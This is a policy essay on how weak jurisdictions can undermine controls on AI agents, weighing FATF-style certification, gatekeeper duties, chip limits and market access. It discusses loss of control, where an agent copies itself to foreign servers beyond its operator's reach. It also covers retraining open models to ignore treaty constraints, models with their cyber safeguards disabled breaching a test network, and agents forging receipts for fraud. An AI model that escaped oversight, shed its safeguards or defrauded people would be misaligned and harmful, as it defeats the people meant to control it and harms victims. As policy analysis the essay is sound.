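None of these companies moved to escape a rule about what an agent may do, but there have been hardly any binding rules of that kind. The EU's rules for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. A firm that sells hiring agents could not avoid them by moving to Panama unless it also gave up its European customers. A firm with no European customers could avoid them by moving, and registering a new company would cost little compared with complying.

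## When one weak jurisdiction is enough to defeat a control

Once strict rules for AI agents take effect, some firms will probably move abroad to avoid them. How much that matters depends on how many firms move and what they can do from there. If a tenth of the world's bill-dispute agents end up in a lax country, the other nine tenths still follow the rules. A criminal group that can shut down power grids, however, remains a serious threat if it finds one safe country, even if police have stopped every similar group elsewhere.

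### When moving pays

A firm gains by moving if

*C* > *M* + *V*

where *C* is what the rule costs it each year, *M* is the yearly cost of having its legal home somewhere else, and *V* is the yearly profit from customers it can no longer serve after the move.

Suppose the operator of the bill-dispute agent had started in Lisbon, with customers across the EU who bring in €300,000 of profit. Complying with a strict rule costs it €60,000 a year, mostly wages for someone to watch the agent. A company in Panama with a local director and a bank account costs €15,000 a year. If the rule covers only firms located in the EU, the operator keeps its customers when it leaves, so *V* is zero and moving saves €45,000 a year. If the rule covers everyone who serves people in the EU, *V* is €300,000, far more than the operator would save by moving.

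However, the firm could move and keep serving its EU customers illegally. It would then lose them only if a regulator cut it off, so *V* has to be multiplied by the chance of that. Leaving fines aside, the operator breaks even if that chance is 15% a year. OKX served American customers without registering for about seven years, so some firms may well estimate a lower chance.

Governments can change each of these numbers. Grey-listing Panama would make the bank account harder to get, which raises *M*. Blocking apps and payments raises the chance that the operator loses its customers. Paech's *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* recommends that host countries attach conditions to entry into their markets, which gives them power over firms based abroad. This works better for the EU than for a small country, because an operator will leave a country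 whose customers are worth only €20,000 a year to it, even if it is certain to lose them.

The condition leaves out some reasons to stay in a strict jurisdiction. A founder may not want to live in Panama, and a licence from a strict regulator can win customers and reassure banks, which offsets some of the cost of complying.

### Whether standards race down or up

If firms move to lax countries, governments may loosen their rules to attract or keep them. Both Paech and Marwala, in the UNU essay, warn of such a race to the bottom in digital regulation, but neither offers data, though some exist for older industries.

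Corporate tax fits the theory well. The average statutory rate fell from about 28% in 2000 to about 21% in the early 2020s, according to OECD figures. Pollution rules fit it badly. Jaffe and colleagues (1995) reviewed the research on American manufacturing and found little evidence that environmental rules had done much damage to its competitiveness. The relocation condition explains the difference. A company can book its profits in another country without moving a factory or losing a customer, but moving a steelworks is very expensive, and pollution controls are usually a small part of its costs. Moving an agent operator is much more like booking profits abroad than moving a steelworks.

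The political scientist David Vogel made the opposite case in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, carmakers were not willing to give up its buyers, and in 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to match California's. The law professor Anu Bradford argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that the EU has a similar influence worldwide, but only when the market is large, the regulator is capable and the rules are strict. Firms must also be unable to escape the rules by moving, and must find it cheaper to make one version of a product than several.

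Apple has applied one EU rule worldwide and another mostly within the EU. When the EU required a common charging port, Apple put it on new iPhones everywhere, presumably because two hardware designs would have cost more than one. When the EU required Apple to allow rival app stores, which can be controlled by a setting, Apple allowed them in the EU in 2024 and kept them out almost everywhere else.

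AI agents have parts of both kinds. A developer that trains a model to refuse to forge documents will probably sell the same model everywhere, because training another one for lax countries costs extra. But an operator can require human approval for customers in Lisbon and switch it off for customers in São Paulo. Rules in large markets should therefore improve the behaviour of models more than the behaviour of the firms that run agents on them. Even the effect on models is uncertain, since Meta and OpenAI have both held products back from Europe instead of changing them for everyone.

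The crypto record does not look like a race to the bottom, at least on paper. More countries have passed Travel Rule laws every year, and former havens such as Seychelles have tightened their rules. But enforcement has lagged behind, and some of the pressure on havens probably came from the grey list, for which AI rules have no equivalent. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, but this is weak evidence of a race because the official reason was that standards and supervisors were not ready.

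### The sum and the weakest link

So a plausible future has strict rules in the large markets and a number of lax countries that do not catch up for years. Economists have a way to think about how much the laggards matter. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that people's separate efforts towards a shared good can combine in different ways. If person *i* contributes *x*ᵢ, the total available to everyone can be:

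- **the sum:** *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ, as with cuts in air pollution;
- **the smallest contribution:** min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), the weakest link;
- **the largest contribution:** max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), the best shot, as when one laboratory discovers a vaccine that everybody can use.

In Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link, each resident of a low-lying island builds the sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the rest of the wall is.

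Hirshleifer showed that people should undersupply a weakest-link good by less than a good that depends on the sum of everyone's contributions, because each resident knows that their own stretch decides whether they stay dry. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule, as predicted.

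This is little reassurance about AI. The owner of a low stretch of flood wall gets flooded too, but Panama suffers little if an agent based there cheats Brazilians, and it may earn fees from the operator. Nobody knows how strict the rules have to be, either. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports experiments in which a group had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it was. The uncertainty was especially harmful under the weakest-link rule, where others cannot make up for one person who gives too little.

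In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett applies the distinction to countries. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem in which the last country had a strong reason to finish the job, since it could then stop vaccinating. But some poor countries lacked the means, and the campaign nearly failed. It needed about $100 million of foreign aid to secure benefits of about $1.35 billion a year. Defence against bioterrorism is harder, because each country gets only a fraction of the benefit of its own prevention and cannot count on the others. Barrett therefore expects countries to spend less on preventing an attack and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

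### Harm that grows with volume

Suppose rules cover 80% of some activity worldwide, and a quarter of the covered activity then moves to countries without rules. That quarter is 20% of the total, so the uncontrolled share rises from 20% to 40%.

This is twice as much as the lawmakers planned for, but the rules still cover 60% of the activity. If they halve the harm from that activity, total harm falls by 30%. The rules would increase total harm only if the activity that moved became more than two and a half times as harmful. That could happen if firms left an inspected market for one full of criminals, but it is a demanding condition.

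Pollution moves in the same way. When some countries make polluting more expensive, production shifts to others, which Barrett calls "trade leakage". The treaty that protects the ozone layer dealt with this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out and by paying poorer countries the extra cost of complying.

A single lax country can still let through a large volume of restricted goods. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. American export controls may still have limited China's total supply, if China would otherwise have bought many times more. But smuggling on that scale would defeat a control meant to keep every advanced chip out of China.

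### Harm that one actor can cause

Suppose 100 groups are able to cause a disaster, and each has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.6%, so the chance of at least one disaster is 99.4%. If international rules stop 60 of the groups completely, the remaining 40 still leave an 87.1% chance.

| Groups left | Chance of at least one disaster | Average number of disasters |
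|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |
| 40 | 87.1% | 2 |
| 13 | 48.7% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.1 |

To bring the chance below half, the rules would have to stop 87 of the 100. In this situation, a single permissive country with only a few groups in it can undo most of what the others achieve.

The last column is more encouraging, because stopping 60 groups reduces the average number of disasters from five to two. If each disaster kills a thousand people, the rules save an average of 3,000 lives a year, although the chance of at least one disaster is still 87.1%. That chance is the right measure only if the first disaster is so bad that the later ones hardly matter.

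The result also depends heavily on the assumption that each group has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance were 0.1%, stopping 60 groups would reduce the overall risk from 9.5% to 3.9%, a nearly proportional reduction. Partial coverage therefore does little when the remaining groups together are still likely to cause a disaster, but it helps substantially when they are not.

Real rules would probably do worse than in this calculation, because the 60 groups that obey them would not be a random selection. Launderers look for exchanges outside the Travel Rule, and a group that intends harm has more reason than others to settle where nobody checks.

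### Harm that needs access

The agent that forges receipts can do harm in Brazil only by reaching a Brazilian phone company and a Brazilian bank account. If Brazil's banks refuse 70% of the payments that such agents request, Brazil prevents about 70% of the loss without needing Panama's consent, no matter how many other countries are lax.

Japan used this kind of leverage when it got Binance to move its Japanese customers to a registered local exchange. India's website block worked less well, partly because customers wanted to reach the foreign exchanges. Fraud victims are more likely to cooperate with a block than people avoiding a tax. But banks make mistakes, and they will sometimes block payments to honest foreign services as well as to frauds.

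### Where the risks from agents belong

| Risk | Closest type | What could change the sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Grows with volume, and needs access to victims | One operator may be able to reach victims everywhere |
| Unsafe commercial products | Needs access to customers | Customers may seek out the foreign product |
| Cyberattack | Disputed between access and one actor | How quickly defenders repair their systems |
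| Loss of control of an agent | One actor, if the agent can spread | Whether a compute provider or operator can still stop it |

Fraud has usually required many workers, as in Myanmar's scam centres. If AI agents do the work, an operation in one lax country can grow without hiring anyone. The quarter of activity that moves could expand after it arrives, in which case the 40% figure would be too low. According to Stewart, the upper bound of an estimate by the research group Epoch AI is that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. These agents would still have to get past banks and phone companies to defraud people.

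Unsafe commercial products are the easiest risk for a country to handle alone, because the seller wants paying customers and could lose them. Products that people can download for free and run at home are an exception.

Cyberattack does not belong in the access group, because an attack does not pass through a bank or an app store. Every target is in some country and its owner can defend it, but the barrier is each network's own security, and an attacker who gets into one hospital does not need the others. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests by the British government's AI testing body in which the two models broke into a simulated network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. They did it without human help in every completed run. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks,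 so the conditions were roughly those of an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has removed.

However, defenders have the same tools. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that AI's cyber risks had started to materialise. Lambert thought repairs to the internet had probably sped up too, and saw the reported strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. If so, cyberattack will look more like an access problem in countries that repair their systems quickly, and more like a one-actor problem in countries with old, neglected systems.

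Loss of control means that an agent pursues something its operator did not want and the operator cannot stop it. An agent that stays on one company's servers endangers only that company and its neighbours, but if it can copy itself to rented machines in other countries, one careless laboratory can endanger everyone. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, so any percentage would be a guess. It still counts as a harm that one actor can cause, because no country could rely on its own border controls to keep such an agent out.

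### What falling costs do to a control

The number of groups able to cause a disaster will rise above 100 as AI gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later another model did as well for 0.04 cents.

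At that rate, a capability that costs $10 million to use today would cost about $770,000 in a year, $59,000 in two years and $4,600 in three. A criminal gang could soon afford what only a government or a large company can afford today, and then almost anyone could. The decline slows over time, however. The cost of a new score falls about 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. Even at 5-fold, the $10 million capability would cost $80,000 after three years.

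Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for the real cost of using AI. A real attack involves failed attempts, checking and sometimes physical materials, which may not get cheaper. They also measured the price of running a model, and a low price helps an attacker only if someone lets them run it.

Suppose a control works at first because only two groups have the capability, but falling costs triple the number of groups each year. If each group still has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in a year, the yearly risk of a disaster rises from 10% to 26%, 60% and then 94% over three years. The control fails even if no group breaks it or moves to a weaker jurisdiction, because it relied on there being few groups.

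How long developers' own checks can contain a dangerous capability depends largely on when a comparable open-weight model appears. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models. The gap seems to be longer for hacking. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models did about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier, while the gap through most of 2025 was six to ten months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measured a similar gap for a newer model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that open models that run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

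The FATF took eight months just to fill in the details of its 2018 decision on crypto. If an international rule to keep a particular hacking ability out of criminals' hands took that long, software with that ability might be available for download before the rule arrived.

Nuclear weapons are a misleading comparison for AI. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, but the number needed for a given ability keeps falling.

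The AI policy researcher Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, therefore distinguishes two aims a government may have: limiting who can do some fixed thing, such as help a novice hack a power grid, and watching the most advanced systems at any given time. Limiting access gets harder every year, but watching the most advanced systems remains feasible because building them still takes enormous resources. Similarly, in the simple model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), better efficiency lets more developers reach a given ability, but the biggest investors use the same improvements to stay ahead.

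The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in California's law falls between these aims. It is meant to identify the most advanced models, but it is fixed, so as training becomes more efficient, developers can build models with today's dangerous abilities using fewer operations and stay below the threshold.

Toner suggests treating the delay before a fixed ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", time to repair software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case, arguing that controlling who develops and obtains advanced AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. On this view, a rule that applies in only some countries can still be worth having if it delays the spread by a few months and defenders use that time. One objection is that six months is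 very little time for a hospital or a water company to replace its old systems, and Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short.

Toner is also much less confident that adaptation would work against loss of control, since people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. The case for stopping this risk at its source is stronger. Only a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, can build the most advanced systems at any given time, so only a few countries matter for the newest models. A lax country elsewhere becomes a problem for this risk when a months-old agent running on rented servers is capable enough to escape control.

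## Proposals to hold weak jurisdictions to a common standard on AI

Imposing duties on its own banks and app stores does not protect a country from harm that one laboratory or hidden server abroad can cause to everyone. To address those risks, it needs other governments to have rules too, including some that see no reason to. Most proposals for getting them to adopt rules borrow from the FATF, aviation and shipping, or nuclear arms control.

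### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Its assessors would check whether a country had written common rules into its law and whether its regulator could enforce them. These two checks resemble the FATF's two ratings. National regulators would still inspect the companies, partly because foreign inspectors in an American laboratory could learn how it trains its models.

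Trager and colleagues sketch three licences that every certified country would have to require:

- one for developing and releasing a model above a threshold, for example 10²⁴ training operations;
- one for companies that train models with large amounts of computing;
- one for data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computers to unlicensed AI firms and would have to report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes.

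The first threshold is now too low. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier for California's threshold, 10²⁴ operations would take 1,000 chips 29 days and cost about $1.4 million, which many start-ups can afford. The proposal allows the number to change over time, but a body that decides by consensus might change it slowly.

Members would put pressure on uncertified countries by refusing AI products whose supply chains include them, and could also stop exporting chips and models to them. Aviation and shipping already work roughly like this. A United Nations agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. Ships from countries with poor oversight can face costly inspections or lose access to foreign ports.

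In a stronger version, a country would have to put these trade restrictions into its own law to get certified. Governments usually hope that others will punish an offender. Here the punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to act together to prevent it. Trager and colleagues accept that this version would be harder to launch and that one large market leaving could lead others to leave.

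A certification body names the countries that pass, so it shuts out any country that has not yet been assessed. Under the FATF's system, which names the countries that fail, unassessed countries trade as normal. By 2026, seven years after the interpretive note, assessors had rated 149 countries on the crypto standard, or about 21 a year. At that pace, assessing all 205 jurisdictions would take almost ten years. The certification body could issue provisional certificates to every country in the meantime, but it would then put no pressure on any of them for years.

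### Copying the FATF more directly

Shlomit Wagman used to chair the FATF's risk group and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) argues that nuclear arms control is the wrong model for AI. Nuclear weapons were state programmes with identifiable facilities, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that, like banks, is already spread around the world.

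Wagman would begin with shared commitments on risks that most governments already recognise. Criteria would then measure real-world outcomes, because technical requirements would be obsolete within months. Panels of public and private experts would assess both companies and states. Those that met the criteria would gain trust and market access, and the rest would face escalating costs.

The essay does not explain who would impose the costs. It also slightly overstates adoption. Wagman writes that more than 120 countries have adopted the FATF's crypto framework, but in the 2026 survey only 95 reported a licensing requirement and 91 a Travel Rule law. Wagman's figure is closer to the 124 countries that had assessed the risks, which is the easiest step.

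Shankar's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* presents the FATF as a model for spreading the G7's code of conduct on AI. The FATF also started with the G7, and its members now include China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. Shankar suggests that national AI safety institutes could play the role for AI that financial intelligence units play in fighting money laundering, and that regional bodies could adapt the standard to local risks.

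Shankar also concedes that the FATF's lists do not transfer easily to AI, and that critics think the FATF is slow and has too many requirements. For AI, the nearest equivalent to listing a country might be to limit its access to advanced models or cloud computing, but Shankar thinks the G7 would first have to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection.

### Newer proposals on chips and agents

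Many newer proposals focus on hardware. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a United Nations brief (2025), calls computing power one of the most promising areas for checking what AI developers do, because advanced AI requires it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying and enforcing an international agreement. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track chip production, but only three would control exports of AI chips, and only one would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement. The gap on cloud access is significant because Chinese companies have already used rented chips in South-East Asia to get around export controls.

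The strictest drafts aim to prevent AI far more capable than humans. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would bar countries outside the treaty from owning or operating chips that might lead to such a system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would give each member of its executive council a veto over the technical body's decisions.

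Proposals written for agents are fewer and mostly more modest. In the United States, a draft law that DLA Piper (2026) describes would require companies to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, before their agents could represent users, and to keep real-time records of what the agents did. Senator Mark Warner has since introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would require certain online platforms to admit authorised agents from other companies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

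*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states design their agents to follow instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. This could reduce the need for intrusive inspections, but an operator with a copy of an open-weight model could probably retrain it to ignore the treaty.

### What takes the place of the foreign bank

Grey-listing puts pressure on a country because foreign banks earn little from a risky customer and could lose a lot by keeping one. Suppose a New York bank earns $10,000 a year from a small Panamanian bank's account, and estimates a one in 20,000 chance that the account will lead to a $100 million fine. The expected fine is $5,000, so it keeps the account. If Panama is grey-listed and the New York bank raises its estimate to one in 2,000, the expected fine rises to $50,000 and it closes the account.

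The bill-dispute operator rents an eight-chip server from a data centre, which receives about $140,000 a year for it at $2 per chip-hour. No law fines the data centre for what the agent does, so it has no reason to drop the customer even if every government condemns Panama. A measure can work like the grey list only if some firm or government loses more by dealing with the agent than by refusing.

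| Lever | Who would apply the pressure | How an open-weight agent could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing where the users are | The users' government, and platforms that check for a licence | The user runs it at home, or it poses as the user |
| Duties on gatekeepers | Cloud, model, app store and payment firms that fear a fine | It runs on the operator's own server and takes stablecoins |
| Conditional market access | Governments of large markets | The finished product does not show which model is inside |
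| Limits on inputs | The few countries that make or export advanced chips | It needs few chips, and they may already be in the country |
| Public listing | Banks, if the agent's income could get them fined | It earns nothing, or earns it outside banks |

### Licences and registration

Foreign crypto exchanges often ignored host countries' licensing rules because they could sign up customers without a licence. Combining the two American ideas might work better for AI agents. If platforms had to admit registered agents and could refuse the rest, there would be a reason to register, and platforms would do the checking that a distant regulator cannot.

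A shopping site can ask for an agent's registration whether the agent runs on a secret model or on open weights. This check fails if the agent logs in with the customer's password and looks like the customer. AI Frontiers notes that agents, unlike people, can split into versions, exist as identical copies or merge, and that an identity system would have to track this. Otherwise an operator that lost its registration could start again the same day with the same agent under a new name. If a person downloads an agent and runs it at home, there may be no provider to register.

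### Cloud companies, model providers and payment firms

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the most dramatic use of a gatekeeper so far. In June 2026, the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days. Any foreign operator that had built its agent on one of those models would have lost it at once, regardless of its own country's laws. Grey-listing takes years to have a similar effect, if it ever does.

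But the outage also hit customers who had done nothing wrong, and it gave other countries a reason to depend less on American models. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, warns that wanting to train frontier models at home can weaken a country's incentive to accept outside safety limits. A government that uses this power too often may end up with more developers it cannot control.

Cloud companies would need a legal duty like the one attached to the data-centre licence in the certification proposal. That licence would cover a Malaysian provider with more than 1,000 chips, even if the bill-dispute operator rents only eight of them. But the provider would have to report only high-risk uses, and disputing phone bills is probably not one.

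Payment firms are closer to having such duties. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has proposed that financial firms give their AI agents individual identifiers, require human approval for transactions above certain amounts, limit agents' direct access to payment systems and keep audit trails (TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*). Reuters reported in June that the guidelines are not binding. They cover banks' own agents, but a bank that can recognise those agents could extend the same checks to agents acting for its customers.

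An operator can avoid the model provider by using open weights, the cloud company by running its own server, and the bank by using stablecoins. But each step adds expense or loses customers, and few ordinary consumers want to pay in crypto for help with a phone bill.

### Market access and chips

Refusing imports works well for aircraft because a plane has to land somewhere, and the authorities there can turn it away. An AI agent that works over the internet does not pass through customs, and Trager and colleagues note that software is harder to control than physical products. For consumer services, an import ban would in practice mean telling app stores and banks to refuse the service, so the ban would be only as effective as the duties on those firms.

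The rule's wording also matters. In one passage of the proposal, every country in a product's supply chain must be certified, which would keep out the Panamanian operator. In another, members require only that training took place in a certified country, so the Panamanian agent would pass because its model comes from France.

A market-access rule should work better when the buyer is a hospital or an insurance company in a member country, because such buyers check their suppliers and stand to lose from breaking the rule. But if a supplier builds on an open-weight model from an uncertified country, the buyer may be unable to tell. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so if China did not join, members would have to ban many ordinary products or ignore the rule.

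Limits on chip exports let a few governments put pressure on other countries. These limits can slow the training of very large models, but they do little about agents, which can run on a single server. Chips already in a country also keep working after exports stop.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal that could avoid this problem. Chips for frontier models would need continuously renewed licences and could detect their own location. If a chip stopped working when its licence ran out, any agent running on it would stop too, including an open-weight agent on the operator's own premises.

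It would be difficult to persuade the leading AI countries to build such a switch into their chips. The paper argues that manufacturers would prefer one multilateral standard to several national ones and would gain access to more markets. That argument is reasonable for manufacturers but weaker for a government that has to buy chips a foreign authority can turn off. Older chips without the switch would also stay in use for years.

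### A public list for AI

A list of countries with weak AI rules would not by itself give banks a reason to act, since banks have no duty to check what agents do. Forged receipts are a partial exception, because the money an agent earns by forging them is the proceeds of crime, and banks already risk fines for handling it. If banks believed that many operators in a listed country ran such agents, they might check payments to its firms more closely, as they do after grey-listing.

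So a list could use some of the FATF's leverage against fraud, and perhaps against extortion. It would not put the same pressure on a country whose agents caused a blackout or escaped control without earning money. For those risks, cloud companies and chip suppliers would have to apply the pressure, and they would need legal duties tied to the list.

### Who would list Washington or Beijing

The United States and China lead in AI, and either would be hard to list. The FATF has never put a G7 country on its grey list. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, which Trager co-wrote, found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute.

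China and the United States are talking about AI, but nothing they have agreed so far lets either country assess the other. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). By the middle of November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). Later that month Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

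One reply is that the body could be useful without ever listing the United States or China. The FATF has never listed the United States, but countries such as Seychelles still tightened their crypto rules. Foreign AI agents can defraud citizens of both countries, and neither government gains much from lax rules in Panama. Trager and colleagues add that the leading powers share an interest in keeping small actors from threatening them with AI, and suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

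This is a good reply for fraud and most commercial harms. It does not work for loss of control of the most advanced systems, because those systems come from the United States and China. A body that could not assess those two countries would miss most of that risk. Wagman calls an understanding between them essential but not sufficient, and for this risk it would have to come first. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, the main obstacle to such an understanding is political.

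### Nothing to assess against

The FATF started from a crime that most governments already recognised. For AI agents, by contrast, the non-profit Partnership on AI lists unclear liability and conflicting national rules among the main gaps in governance across borders. Even the United States has no agreed test for its own models. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes US vetting of new models as voluntary and ad hoc, and says CAISI, the office that does the testing, has a budget of $15 million.

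That budget also raises the problem of finding assessors. The FATF can borrow experts from finance ministries, central banks and police forces. By contrast, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2023 United Nations University working paper, observes that AI safety expertise and computing power are concentrated in a few companies, mostly American. A country might reasonably object to a bad rating from assessors borrowed from its competitors.

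Trager and colleagues propose that states agree on the organisation first, within six months of a summit, and work out the standards separately. This might save time, but the organisation could not find any jurisdiction non-compliant until the standards were ready.

Wagman's outcome criteria are a better approach, because assessors can measure some outcomes without agreement on what a safe agent is. They could measure how many days a country needs to identify an agent's operator after a foreign complaint, and how many more to make the operator stop the agent. They could send test requests instead of relying on a questionnaire. French, Spanish and Nigerian investigators would have learned more from such a test of crypto havens than from the havens' ratings.

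### Eight years is too long

The FATF decided to cover crypto in 2018, and by 2026 only 36 countries had enforced the Travel Rule. AI agents are changing much faster than exchanges did, so a standard for agents that took as long to enforce would probably describe products no longer on sale.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FATF extended its work to terrorist financing in about seven weeks. That package included the rule for bank transfers that later became the Travel Rule, though countries took several years to apply it. The FATF's quick response fits the argument in Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Governments could prepare by drafting a text in advance, though a rule they adopt in a panic may be bad.

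Using existing organisations could also save time. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), the FATF, the large payment companies and the body that defines the internet's technical standards are already working on how their systems can handle agents. They have members, staff and procedures, which a new organisation would need years to build. But they would cover only payments and network traffic, and none of them is responsible for dealing with an agent that damages a hospital's computers.

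### Who pays

Poorer countries have reason to distrust another rating system. After the FATF's meeting in February 2024, 12 of the 21 countries on the grey list were in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing* by RUSI, a London think tank. U4 Anti-Corruption Helpdesk's *The FATF process and low and middle income countries* reports criticism that richer countries still largely drive the agenda, and recommends giving poorer ones stronger rights in the plenary.

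An AI certification system could do more harm to the countries it excludes than grey-listing does. A grey-listed country keeps some access to foreign banks, whereas an uncertified one could lose access to the chips and models that its schools and clinics use. Many poor countries would also wait longest for an assessment.

Trager and colleagues suggest that their proposed organisation could inspect companies on behalf of any country that asked. The country would save the cost of building a technical regulator and would only have to impose penalties. The UN aviation agency set a precedent when it organised help for Kyrgyzstan from several countries after an audit in 2016. Small crypto regulators could have benefited from such a service. It would not help with a government that has the money but prefers not to act.

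### Whether a small group is enough

A few countries could act without the global body. Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan. In a 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues, which covered only a minority of the world total, the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power and China about 15%. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China (EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*).

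Trager and colleagues accept that a club would be faster to set up and its members would share information more readily, but they expect it to have less legitimacy among non-members. The nine governments' accord illustrates this, because it protects technology from China and gives China no reason to join.

A small group of countries might well be enough for rules on training the most advanced models, since a group that included both the United States and China would cover nearly all the companies that can do it. It would not be enough for rules on agents, because one server can run a capable open-weight model and dozens of countries have suitable servers. A group without China would also leave out the main source of those models.

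### One agent service, lever by lever

Suppose Brazil, France and Malaysia have joined a new AI body and Panama has not. The Panamanian bill-dispute firm earns $400,000 a year from Brazilian customers after wages and other costs. It pays the French developer $100,000 to use the model, leaving a profit of $300,000. Then a Brazilian phone company notices the same forged receipt in hundreds of complaints.

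Brazil's licensing rules require foreign agent services to register, but this service never did. The regulator writes to Panama and gets no answer. It also tells phone companies to accept complaints only from registered agents, but this has little effect because the agent sends complaints from each customer's own email account.

**Gatekeepers.** The French developer closes the firm's account within days of hearing from the regulator. The firm switches to an open-weight model on an eight-chip server in Malaysia for $140,000 a year, which cuts its profit to $260,000. Malaysia then orders the data centre to end the contract, and the firm rents a similar server in another non-member country at the same price.

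Next, Brazil's banks stop the agent from connecting to customers' accounts, and the firm asks to receive its fees in stablecoins. If half of its customers leave, it still makes a profit of $60,000. Its server cost is fixed, so it loses money once more than 65% have left. If it can instead pay for the model per request, through a host that doesn't check who its customers are, its costs fall along with its income, and the banks would have to drive away nearly all of its customers to make it unprofitable.

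**Market access.** A rule based only on where a model was trained would have allowed the firm to operate while it used the French model. A rule covering the whole supply chain would bar the firm, but Brazil would have to enforce it through the same banks and app stores.

**Inputs.** Members stop exporting advanced chips to Panama, where the firm has never had any. The data centre the firm now uses may find it harder to buy new chips, but its existing ones will run for years.

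The body's assessors write a bad report on Panama. If the body follows the FATF's timetable for Kuwait, it lists Panama 20 months later. Panamanian banks complain to their government, which remembers the FATF's grey list and passes a law on agents. By then the founder has closed the company and registered another in a different non-member country. If the founder still lives in Panama City, the new law could cover them as an individual. If not, Panama's new supervisor will be looking for the operator of a closed company.
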